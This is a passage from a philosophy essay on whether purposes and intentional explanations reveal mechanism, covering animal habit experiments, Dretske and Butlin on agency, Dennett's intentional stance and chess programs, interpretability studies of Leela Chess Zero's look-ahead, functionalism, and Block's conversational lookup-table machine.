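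Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, had no more success with the other standard test, which makes responding prevent the reward. These failures don't show that people lack habits, because people may be good at overriding a habit when they have time to think. In some experiments, participants made the habitual response when forced to respond very quickly, but the same people chose according to their goals when they had longer. More practice may also be necessary. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* suggests that repetition might take weeks or months to have a measurable effect. In that study, repetition made participants describe their responses as more automatic but did not make them less sensitive to the outcome.

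### Wanting and believing

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that these experiments could tell us when an animal's action deserves an intentional explanation. The action must depend on a desire for an outcome and on a belief that the action will bring it about, and the two must combine rationally. This gives an experimenter two things to vary:

- **The desire:** if the outcome loses its value for the animal, the action should become less frequent.
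- **The belief:** if the action stops producing the outcome, or starts preventing it, the animal should change what it does.

Devaluation tests the first. An omission schedule, under which the animal gets food only by *not* doing something, can test the second. Wayne Hershberger used one with chicks whose food bowl retreated when they ran towards it and approached when they walked away. The chicks kept running towards it.

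Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that nobody can test a belief on its own, because an animal that fails to change its behaviour may have a belief or desire that the experimenter didn't think of. They also thought the proposal took too little account of an animal's natural surroundings and evolutionary history. They pointed out that Hershberger's chicks still got food about 30 per cent of the time, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching food is the way to get it.

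Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, answer the point about the chicks with the record of one pigeon. A small visual signal had always come before food, so the pigeon pecked at it. Then each peck began to cancel the food, so the signal no longer led to food and the pecking died away. Once the pigeon stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. This cycle happened twice in 40 trials. Occasional rewards for pecking can't explain the pattern, because the food that revived the pecking came when the pigeon *didn't* peck. A pigeon acting on a belief that pecking brings food should have become less inclined to peck.

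They largely accept the objection about testing beliefs one at a time, and give an example of how an experimenter could go wrong. Suppose hungry rats learn to work for a sugar solution and are then made thirsty instead. One would expect them to want the solution more than dry pellets, but their behaviour changes only if they have previously consumed both while thirsty. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, confirmed a similar result for rats that were less hungry than before, which kept pressing at the usual rate unless they had already eaten the pellets in that state. Apparently a rat has to eat a food when full to learn what the food is worth to it in that state. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, argues more generally that we can tell what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and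 vice versa.

Allen and Bekoff also objected that a mental state, perhaps a bee's map of its surroundings, might affect behaviour without combining rationally with anything. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could then tell the bee's map from an inner state that isn't about anything. This is a fair question about evidence, but it doesn't rule out the kind of mental state Allen and Bekoff describe.

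An animal could fail the devaluation test and still have a representation of the food. *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (Castelfranchi, 2022) describes a mechanism in which a situation triggers an action together with an expectation of its result. A driver brakes automatically at a red light and expects the car to slow down. If it does, the success strengthens the routine. But the expectation doesn't select the action, so a rat that worked this way would go on pressing for spoiled food until the results disappointed it. Failing the test therefore shows only that the rat doesn't use a representation of the food's present value in choosing to press.

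### What set up the connection

Food still helps explain a habitual press, because the rat would not have the habit if pressing had never produced food. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause that help make sense of this. A triggering cause sets off a movement, and a structuring cause is whatever made the system respond to that trigger with that movement. When a visitor presses a doorbell, her finger triggers the ringing, but the button rings a bell rather than opening the garage because an electrician wired it that way.

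In the overtrained rat, the sight of the lever triggers the press. The pellets that followed earlier presses shaped this connection, so they explain why the rat now has it, and the connection explains why the rat presses.

Dretske thought that learning could also make a movement depend on what an inner state is *about*. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out his theory using a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Three conditions have to hold:

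1. The bird has an inner state that occurs when red pellets are in view.
2. It learns to peck when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly *because* the state goes with red pellets.

The state then has the function of indicating red pellets, and Dretske was willing to call it a belief that they are there. Pecking is an action because the belief causes it, and does so because of what the belief is about.

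By this standard a habitual press can be an action governed by thought. Heyes and Dickinson would not call it intentional, because the food's current value does not affect it. Their criterion concerns what an inner state can do now, while Dretske's also concerns how it came to do it. Dennett objected to Dretske's added requirement, asking why learning should matter when evolution or a designer could set up the same connection. Part of the answer is that thermostats would otherwise count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. This is a reason to add some further condition, but a weak argument that the condition should be learning.

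### From the rat to trained machines

Butlin agrees that learning is required but thinks Dretske's theory is too broad. His example is AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, it assigned a probability to each category, then used the correct label to adjust its connections. It developed internal patterns that correlated with pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" when they occurred because of that correlation. It therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

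According to Butlin, AlexNet is not sensitive to the consequences of its outputs. Its answer to one image has no effect on which image comes next. A program trained by reinforcement learning receives rewards instead of correct answers, and its actions affect the situations it will face later. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent only if it learned to produce its outputs through a process that takes account of how they affect later situations and promotes reward over a series of steps.

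Q-learning, one method of this kind, keeps an estimate *Q* of the total reward to expect from each action *a* in each situation *s*. After every step it moves the estimate in the direction of an error:

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best action there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that going left in a simple game earns 1 point and ends the round. Going right earns nothing but leads to a room where pressing a button earns 10 points and ends the round. Let γ be 0.9, start every estimate at 0 and correct half the error each time. On the first trip to the right, the estimate for the button rises to 5, while the estimate for going right stays at 0. On the second trip, the error for going right is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. This is more than the 1 point for going left, so the program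 has learned to go right because it can press the button afterwards.

We can now spoil the button, as Adams and Dickinson spoiled the food, by setting the program's estimate for it to 0 without letting the program play. Suppose the program has also learned that going left is worth 1 point. Its estimate for going right is still 2.25, so it goes right twice before that estimate falls below 1 and it changes direction. R-Max, another program that Butlin discusses, keeps one table of where each action leads and another of the rewards, and looks several steps ahead before it acts. If we set the button's reward to 0 in the reward table, R-Max goes left immediately. By the test used for rats, the first program has a habit and R-Max is goal-directed.

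Butlin counts the rat as an agent with goals whether its lever-pressing is goal-directed or habitual, and he says his account of goals is not meant to capture that difference. On his view, a program that stops learning after training is still an agent, because the right kind of process produced its present responses. He does not count language models trained only to predict the next word as agents, because their outputs during training did not affect what they received next. That reason would not apply to a model given further training in which its outputs did affect its later inputs and it learned from the results of whole sequences.

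Butlin's hardest case is a program that copies another. An engineer could record what a reinforcement learner does in every situation and train a second program to give the same responses, using the recordings as correct answers. Butlin holds that the copy is not an agent, although it behaves like the original, because its training took no account of the results of its actions. Perhaps the two programs could end up with the same internal connections. If so, as with the two engineers' wall-following robots, we could tell only from their histories which one had a goal in Butlin's sense.

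## Chess programs: the reply from the intentional stance

Butlin needs to know a program's history before he can say whether it has a goal. Daniel Dennett, who often used chess programs as examples, thought that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent, whatever its history or internal workings. He called this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. He thought that purposes tell us something about mechanism, even though his view seems to support the argument that they tell us nothing.

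### Three ways to predict a move

Suppose a computer is playing Black. A white pawn has just attacked the black queen. Black can't capture the pawn, but the queen can escape by taking an undefended rook. Three observers try to predict the computer's move.

The first takes the physical stance. She measures the voltages throughout the machine and uses the laws of physics to calculate how they will change, up to the point where the machine displays its move. If she makes no mistakes, her prediction will be right, but nobody could finish the calculation by hand.

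The second takes the design stance. He assumes the machine works as designed, and he reads its program. The program examines each legal move and each possible reply, counts a queen as nine points and a rook as five, and chooses the move with the best worst-case result. Taking the rook gains five points, moving the queen elsewhere gains nothing, and leaving it in place loses nine. He predicts the queen will take the rook, without knowing what the chips are made of.

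The third takes the intentional stance. She supposes that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and can see where the pieces are. Taking a free rook helps Black to win, so she also predicts the capture, without having looked at the program or the wiring.

| Stance | What the observer needs | What can spoil the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | the state of every part and the laws of physics | an error in measuring or calculating |
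| Design | the program, and the assumption that the machine is working | a fault in the machine |
| Intentional | the position, the rules and the aim of winning | a fault, or a program that plays badly |

If the position is changed so that taking the rook lets White force checkmate on his second move after the capture, the program still takes it, because it looks no further than White's first reply. The second observer foresees this blunder, but the third does not, because she expects a good player to avoid it. If she sees several such blunders, she may conclude that the program can't look that far ahead, and so learn something about the mechanism that she didn't learn from its good moves.

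The intentional stance leaves out how the computer finds its move, and it seldom predicts a single move. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimates that it can usually rule out only about 90 per cent of the legal moves, which would leave three out of thirty. The stance also applies equally well to players that work differently. According to MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, Garry Kasparov could ignore lines of play that the computer Deep Blue had to examine one by one, so the two must have searched very differently shaped sets of possibilities. The article nevertheless denies that they chose their moves by entirely different means.

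### The queen that comes out early

In "A Cure for the Common Code?", an essay reprinted in *Brainstorms* (first published in 1978), Dennett (1981) reports that the designer of one chess program said a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is useful to an opponent, who can expect to chase the queen around the board. The program contains many explicit representations, but none of them means anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerges from the rest of what the program does.

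Suppose a chess program adds a tenth of a point to a position's score for every move its pieces could make. After each side has advanced its king's pawn two squares, White's queen has four possible moves from its home square, but it would have thirteen from h5. A program that scored positions this way would tend to bring its queen out, even though its programmer had written only a rule about freedom of movement.

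Dennett was arguing against Jerry Fodor, who held in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that a person who believes it will rain has an inner sentence meaning that it will rain. This view is attractive partly because it explains how a belief's meaning could affect behaviour. As *Does Semantics Run the Psyche* (2015) summarises it, attitudes have their effects through a syntactic structure that reflects their content. A brain can't react to meaning directly, but it could react to the form of an inner sentence, as a calculator reacts to the form of a numeral. The remark about the queen seems to be true without any such sentence in the program, and Dennett saw no reason to expect attributed beliefs to match inner sentences more closely in people.

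Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) by distinguishing the rules a system follows from the representations it applies them to. He accepted that a chess program can follow a rule that isn't written down anywhere. But the program calculates with representations of the board, including positions that might arise later, so those representations must really be there. He argued that if a thought is a step in a mental process, something inside the system has to represent its content explicitly.

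With this reply, Fodor gives up the claim that every true attribution matches an inner sentence, but he keeps a useful distinction. "It likes to get its queen out early" describes a tendency that many mechanisms could produce. "It took the rook because it had worked out that White couldn't recapture" describes a step in choosing a move, and it would be false of a program that always took rooks without considering White's response.

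Dennett (1988) was still doubtful in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, because inner states might have meanings and cause behaviour yet be too unlike beliefs to vindicate our ordinary explanations. He was happy for psychologists to try Fodor's bold theory, because biologists had learned a great deal by treating Mendel's genes as real units in the DNA, even if the molecular details turn out not to match those units very well. He objected more strongly to the definite content the theory gives every thought. A small child may use the word "father" and recognise her own father, but show no sign of understanding "male" or "parent". On Fodor's view there is a fact about whether she already has the adult concept, even if no test could reveal it. Dennett found it more natural to say that she acquires it gradually.

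### Patterns that physics misses

In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they can foresee every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But unless they take the intentional stance, they will miss a real pattern, which is that he could have placed the same order with quite different movements and had the same effect on the market.

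Dennett made "really there" more precise ten years later, by asking how briefly one can describe something. He prints a picture of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to make thick vertical bars, and then adds random errors. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). It may be shorter to state the rule and list the exceptions. If each dot independently has a chance *q* of being wrong, a standard result of information theory gives the average length of the best list of exceptions as about 900 × *H*(*q*) bits, where

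*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*).

Specifying which dots are wrong takes about 73 bits if 1 per cent of them are wrong, 422 if 10 per cent are and 730 if 25 per cent are. At 50 per cent it takes 900, as many as listing every dot, so stating the rule saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

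He applies this idea to a chess player in the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell will be on if three of its eight neighbours are on, stay as it is if two are on, and be off otherwise. Some groups of cells hold together and travel across the grid, and mathematicians have proved that a general-purpose computer could be built from such groups. In principle, that computer could play chess. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across.

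Someone predicting the next chess move from the physical stance would have to apply the rule to trillions of cells over a few hundred thousand ticks. From the design stance, she could follow the computer's symbols and states instead. From the intentional stance, she would only have to work out a good move for White and translate it back into a pattern of cells. She might be wrong, since the program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and break the machine, but she would save an enormous amount of work.

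This shortcut works only because somebody has arranged the ten trillion cells to play chess, and almost any other arrangement would do nothing that resembled it. So if the intentional stance keeps working, we have strong evidence that the system is organised to play well. Conclusion (b), that a purpose does not narrow the range of mechanisms at all, is therefore false here. But (a) is true, because the success doesn't show which of many good chess programs the computer is running.

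Dennett also shows that two different processes can produce the same picture of bars. In the first, a program prints perfect bars and then adds errors. In the second, it scatters black dots more thickly around five centres, then repeatedly picks a small window and gives all its dots the colour of the majority, until fairly sharp edges appear. He takes Fodor to see belief as like the first process, with a clean pattern in the brain that errors partly hide. Dennett finds the second at least as plausible. Our beliefs may look sharply defined because we put them into words, and words are separate items. A brain might also conform to a rule of good reasoning without containing a statement of it, just as the shape of a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics.

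"True Believers" therefore separates two claims. Dennett thinks it is beyond serious doubt that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in what people do. He also thinks there are reasons, though not overwhelming ones, to believe that a roughly matching pattern inside the brain produces it.

### Are beliefs only tools for prediction?

Many philosophers have accused Dennett of turning beliefs into mere instruments. If having a belief amounts to being predictable by someone who attributes it, the belief looks like a convenient fiction, and a fiction can't cause anyone's actions. Dennett invited the charge by writing, in the introduction to *Brainstorms*, that someone believes snow is white if and only if we can predictively attribute that belief to them. He admits that this looks circular, but replies that we need only a systematic way of making the attributions and evidence that they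 predict well. Two people can then have the same belief even if their brains share no physical state or program.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett says that much of Dennett's writing sounds as if attributing beliefs and desires to an animal needed no justification, because we may look at the animal however we like. Bennett recommends justifying these attributions on the grounds that they reveal patterns we would otherwise miss, which is also the idea behind his unity condition.

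Dennett's *Real Patterns* comes close to that answer. It compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are only points but help us predict how things will tip and fall. One critic had objected to Dennett that centres of gravity are useful fictions, and another, Fred Dretske, that they are real. Dennett replies that being well defined isn't enough to make such a point worth taking seriously. He could define "Dennett's lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, but it would be useless. People use beliefs to predict one another much better than chance, whereas nobody has grown rich by betting on the patterns that astrologers see everywhere.

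Dennett also denies that beliefs would have no effects. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. What the sign leads passers-by to believe predicts the size of the crowd far better than the colour of the letters. An experimenter could vary both and measure the difference, and for him that is enough to show that the meaning makes a causal difference.

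Dennett's realism about beliefs has a limit, though. Suppose Brown and Jones both know Ella well but describe her beliefs and desires somewhat differently. Each predicts most of what she does and dismisses the errors as noise. They could disagree about something as grave as whether she will take her own life, and Dennett thinks there might be no deeper fact about which description gives her real beliefs, even after she has acted. He accepts that a close enough look at her brain might have shown what she was about to do, but says that anyone who looked would no longer be taking the intentional stance.

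That is a fair description of his method, but it doesn't settle what we are claiming when we give either description. If Brown says only that Ella tends to be gloomy in winter, he may be summarising her behaviour. But if he says that she stayed at home on Monday because she expected to meet someone at the party, he seems to be saying what led to her decision, and evidence about what happened inside her could show that he is wrong. Dennett declines to say whether his view is a kind of realism or instrumentalism, and leaves those labels to anyone who finds them helpful.

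### Looking for the mating line

Researchers can examine the inside of a chess program without damaging it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a neural network with a hand-written procedure that tries out lines of play. For the whole program, "it saw the mate" has an obvious meaning, since the procedure may have reached the mate during its search. They removed the procedure and kept the network, which takes in one position, gives every legal move a probability, and still beats most amateurs.

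Nobody had programmed the network to look ahead. It might have learned to do so, or it might have learned a huge number of rules of thumb about the current position. In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network with no information about the rook's coming move could still choose the knight move because knight sacrifices near the enemy king often work. An observer who says that the network moved the knight because it saw the rook's mate is claiming that information about the rook's move contributed to the choice.

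To find positions in which rules of thumb would probably fail, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a much smaller network did not. Leela's network has 15 layers. At each layer, it holds a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads pass information between squares. The researchers tested for look-ahead in three ways.

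1. **Swapping in activity from another position.** They changed a puzzle slightly, for example by removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They then ran the network on the original puzzle, but replaced the numbers for one square at one layer with those from the changed puzzle. The square where the *third* move would land (h4 in the example) mattered a great deal. Replacing its numbers at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50 per cent to 13. Apart from the first move's destination and the square that differed between the two puzzles, even the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50 per cent to about 37.
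2. **Cutting a connection.** One attention head often passed information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. The researchers set this single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together did much less.
3. **Reading off the future move.** They trained a probe, a small model that reads information from a network's internal activity, to find the third move's destination. It was right 92 per cent of the time. Probes trained on a copy of the network with random connections managed only 15 per cent, so the probe wasn't doing all the work itself.

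The first two tests matter most for the claim about the rook because their interventions changed which move the network favoured. A probe alone can find information that the network never uses. In a further test on longer puzzles, the researchers blocked information about what the piece could do after its third move, such as a rook's attack along a row. This lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases.

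Jenner and colleagues tested only positions that were likely to need look-ahead and that Leela solved. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often because White had sacrificed a piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The researchers followed a single line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. They couldn't describe the procedure it uses.

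In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used probes to find information in the network about the fifth move and a little about the seventh, though the probes were not very accurate that far ahead. He also found evidence that the network considers alternative lines. When he disrupted the squares that mattered for one line, the network often switched to the other. But different kinds of puzzle depended on different attention heads. The head that Jenner's group had singled out was very important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less important otherwise. The explanation "it looked ahead" may therefore cover several mechanisms even within one network.

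### Mates that the network finds and rejects

The most interesting follow-up for our question looks at puzzles that Leela gets wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final output stage to its earlier layers to see which move it would have chosen had it stopped there. Often, an earlier layer had the winning move and the last one replaced it. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles of this kind, of which 45.6 per cent were lines ending in checkmate.

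Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on puzzles the network failed to solve and found that the look-ahead was working much as it did in solved puzzles. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. Cutting the same connection again made the correct move less likely, and in one puzzle its probability dropped from 5.8 per cent to 1.0 per cent. Look-ahead was therefore making the right move more likely even though the network chose another. An observer who saw only the final move would naturally say that the network had missed the mate.

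In 87.3 per cent of the rejected lines the player had to give up material, and in 68.3 per cent of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. To test whether a preference for safety was responsible, the researchers worked out which change in the network's activity would reduce the effect of the opponent's threats on its choice of move, and made that change at a late layer. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so caution sometimes helps.

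The network's training target does not seem to explain its failures. Its designers trained it to imitate the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the rejected puzzles, it devoted 93.1 per cent of its effort to the correct move on average. A network that imitated the search perfectly would have solved nearly all of them. The researchers think the network's caution is sensible in ordinary games but carries over to positions where it does harm. However, they did their causal tests on only one network, and they can't say exactly how it implements the caution.

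For the solved puzzles, "it moved the knight because it saw the mate" was partly a claim about the mechanism, and in many cases the claim was correct. The network carried information about the rook's move, and that information helped to select the knight's. Fodor expected a step of reasoning to involve explicit, causally active content of this kind, though nobody has shown that the content has the structure of a sentence. The network's success at chess had not already shown that such content was there, because an observer could have predicted the knight move by solving the puzzle herself, and she would have been right even if the network had relied on rules of thumb.

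For the rejected puzzles, "it saw the mate but doesn't like sacrifices" is a better description than "it missed the mate". Like the remark about the queen, "doesn't like sacrifices" names a tendency that nobody has found explicitly represented in the network. Dennett could welcome the new description because it helps an opponent predict the network's play, but it would be hard to reach by watching games. If someone played the knight sacrifice for the network and it then mated with the rook, that would show only that it can find a mate one move away, not that it contained information about the rook's move before the sacrifice.

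## A lookup table that converses like a person: the reply from functionalism

For Dennett, a chess program has beliefs if we can reliably predict its moves by treating it as a rational agent. Functionalists also require the program to have inner states that play the right causal roles, because they define a belief or desire by its causal links to the system's inputs, its other states and its behaviour. If they are right, an intentional explanation is true only of a system whose inner states affect one another in a particular pattern, though those states could be made of almost anything. This applies only to explanations that cite beliefs and desires, so it doesn't cover cases like an eyelid shutting to keep out grit.

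### One belief and two desires

Ruth has heard a forecast of rain. Before she leaves the house, she picks up an umbrella and brings in the washing from the line. We would explain both actions by her belief that it is going to rain, together with her desire to stay dry in one case and her desire for dry washing in the other. This implies that other combinations of the three states would have led her to do other things:

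| Believes it will rain | Wants to stay dry | Wants dry washing | What Ruth does |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | takes the umbrella and brings in the washing |
| yes | no | yes | only brings in the washing |
| yes | yes | no | only takes the umbrella |
| no | yes | yes | neither |

The belief has to combine with either desire, so it can't just be a link from hearing the forecast to picking up the umbrella. Suppose a forecast, dark clouds and a neighbour's warning would each lead Ruth to do the same five things about the rain. Linking each kind of evidence separately to each action would take fifteen links. If all the evidence leads to one state, and that state leads to all the actions, eight links are enough.

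The two designs also differ in how they learn. Suppose a farmer convinces Ruth that low-flying swallows mean rain. If she has a single state for rain, one new link will make the sight of swallows lead to all five actions, but with separate links she would need five new ones. So if her belief explains what she does, we should expect her to bring in the washing when she sees swallows, even if the farmer mentioned only umbrellas.

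The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes a way to state such a pattern without using any mental words, which the philosopher David Lewis developed from a technique of Frank Ramsey's. We write down the causal generalisations about the states and replace the name of each state with a variable. For Ruth, the result might begin like this:

There are states *x*, *y* and *z* such that forecasts of rain tend to cause *x*; *x* and *y* together tend to make her take an umbrella; and *x* and *z* together tend to make her bring in the washing.

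Here *x* is the belief, and *y* and *z* are the desires. A box with a radio receiver, two switches and two motors could satisfy a sentence this short. A serious version would need many more generalisations, including some about how beliefs lead to other beliefs. It would define all of a person's mental states together, by their relations to one another.

### How much organisation a belief requires

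Functionalists define a mental state partly by its relations to other inner states, whereas behaviourists had tried to define it by behaviour alone. For a behaviourist, believing that it will rain is a tendency to do things like take an umbrella. But someone who expects rain may leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. What a belief leads people to do depends on what else they believe and want.

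In the 1960s Hilary Putnam modelled the mind on a machine table, a list of instructions of the form "if in state 1 with input A, produce output B and go into state 2". Each state is a state of the whole machine, so the machine can be in only one at a time, whereas Ruth has a belief and two desires at once. Most functionalists now prefer Lewis's method.

Functionalists disagree about where the generalisations that define mental states should come from. Analytic functionalists rely on what everybody knows about beliefs and desires. Critics worry that systems without minds could meet such loose requirements, and *Troubles with Functionalism*, by Ned Block, suggests the economy of Bolivia as an example. Psychofunctionalists rely on experimental psychology, which might reveal, for example, exactly how memories fade. But then a Martian whose memories faded differently might not count as having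 memories. Defining a belief by a more detailed role tells us more about the mechanism of anything that has the belief, but fewer things will have it.

Either version leaves open what material a mental state is made of. Activity in certain nerve fibres might play the role of pain in humans, while a state of a silicon chip might play it in an android. Philosophers who identified pain with one type of neural activity seemed to imply that no android could be in pain, however similar its inner organisation was to ours. Functionalism avoids that result, which is one of its main attractions and the reason functionalists accept conclusion (a), that a purpose does not determine a single mechanism.

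Block imagined an extreme case of this freedom, a robot controlled by an army of people outside it, each doing the job of one square in a machine table that describes a human being. The robot has the right organisation, but he doubted that it has a mind. William Lycan replied that we are looking at the army too closely. If we shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside somebody's brain, the molecules bouncing around us wouldn't look much like a mind either. Even if the robot has no mind, this shows only that the organisation is not enough for beliefs and desires, which might still require it.

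Organisation may also not determine what a belief is about. Putnam imagined a planet where the streams contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. A woman there might match Ruth in every inner causal relation, yet many philosophers think her beliefs would be about that liquid, not water. As with the two engineers who wrote the same rules for different reasons, we couldn't discover the difference by examining the mechanisms.

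Other critics agree with Sehon that we attribute beliefs partly by applying a norm of rationality, and they object that no causal role can capture such a norm. Many functionalists reply that principles of rationality describe how people's mental states interact under ideal conditions, much as Boyle's law describes an ideal gas. If people's mental states interact in roughly this way, an explanation can show both that an action was reasonable and what caused it.

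### A reply for every conversation

We might suspect that functionalists are only describing Ruth's behaviour in a roundabout way, since the pattern of her states affects what she does. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would converse exactly as a person might without having that pattern of states.

Block starts from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considers a stricter standard, under which something is intelligent (able to think at all, not necessarily clever) if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to *any* sequence of remarks.

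This standard avoids some familiar objections to behaviourism. One is that we can't describe behaviour without already mentioning minds. In another essay, Block points out that the same motions might be throwing something or dancing to get ants off, depending on their mental cause. Typed sentences are easier to describe without mentioning minds, although he admits it is doubtful that anyone could define "sensible" that way. Another objection is that an actor can behave as if in pain without feeling any, but it is hard to see how anything could pretend *perfectly* to be intelligent without being intelligent.

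Block's machine manages this by looking up its replies. Programmers list everything the judge could type first and write one sensible reply to each remark. They then do the same for everything the judge could type after each reply, and continue until they have covered an hour's conversation. They might keep the replies consistent by writing whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine follows the branch of the resulting tree that matches the judge's remarks and prints the reply stored there. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

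If the judge has *m* possible remarks at each turn and takes *n* turns, the number of stored replies is

*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ⁿ.

When *m* is large, almost all of them are for the last turn.

| Possible remarks at each turn | Judge's turns | Stored replies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1,110 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 10³⁰ |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 | about 10⁷⁵ |
| 10¹⁵ | 50 | about 10⁷⁵⁰ |

Block's figure of 10¹⁵ is an arbitrary assumption about how many grammatical English sentences of twenty words make sense. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical ones. Block first imagined a machine that searches a list of whole conversations. An hour's test might contain 100 sentences, 50 from each side, so he put the size of that list at 10¹⁵⁰⁰. The tree is much smaller because only the judge's remarks create new branches, but by the judge's sixth remark it would still contain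 more replies than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰).

### What the table lacks

Suppose the judge types that heavy rain is coming. He might then ask whether to take an umbrella, or he might ask whether to leave his washing out. The machine gives good advice either way. If he had mentioned that he enjoys getting wet, it would have told him to leave the umbrella at home. In conversation it can match every row of the table for Ruth.

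However, no state of the machine plays the role of a belief that it will rain. Its position in the tree depends on everything either side has typed, including the remark about rain, and no separate part of that position is about the rain. If a programmer changed the stored reply about the umbrella, the reply about the washing would stay the same, because the two are separate entries. By contrast, if a surgeon could remove Ruth's belief, both of her actions would change.

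Behaviourists who accept the stricter standard therefore have to count the machine as intelligent, but functionalists do not. Someone exposed the robots in the corridor by changing their surroundings. For an hour, nothing the judge types will expose this machine, so we would have to interfere with its insides or read its program.

Block was not trying to help functionalists. Some of them had defended the robot with its army of helpers by arguing that an inner difference can't matter if it never affects behaviour, and that defence fails if the lookup table has no intelligence. Block claims only that at least one kind of inner process is not enough for intelligence. He denies that all thinking must involve the same kind of process, since Martians could be intelligent even if they reasoned very differently from us.

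### Could such a machine exist, and whose intelligence is it?

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block replies that behaviourists were analysing the concept of intelligence, and a merely possible counterexample can refute an analysis. He adds that the whole table might fit in a space the size of a human head if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible.

This reply works as a defense of a claim about concepts, but the objection still matters to the question of evidence. No complete table for an hour of open conversation could exist in the universe as we know it. Someone who has had such a conversation can therefore rule the table out without examining the mechanism, which is another reason to reject (b), the claim that a purpose does not narrow the range of mechanisms at all. But they can't rule out every simple design. Block suggests that a smaller table combined with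 tricks like Weizenbaum's might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop listening. A demanding conversation is therefore better evidence about the mechanism than small talk is.

Responding to an early version of the paper at a conference in 1978, Dennett proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly in a way that avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block answers that this concedes his main point, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thinks the condition is unclear. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine may qualify, but if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings may not qualify.

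Others might say that the conversation does display intelligence, but the programmers' rather than the machine's. Block agrees, and compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones seems brilliant until we learn his method. Similarly, when the lookup table produces a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation. If engineers instead gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence would be its own, just as ours doesn't belong to our parents.

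Block says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident, rather than its makers, had produced it, because its processing would still be too simple. He admits that he can't say exactly what richer processing would have to be like.

Critics can also look for the fault in the machine's behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. One possible weakness is that the machine couldn't discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished. Block answers that they could have it imitate an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years. But a real castaway could still tell us what he sees in front of him. To match that, Block has to extend the table to cover every possible sequence of sights and sounds. He thinks this is possible in principle because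 a being with sufficiently coarse senses would have only finitely many such sequences.

### Explaining a capacity by simpler capacities

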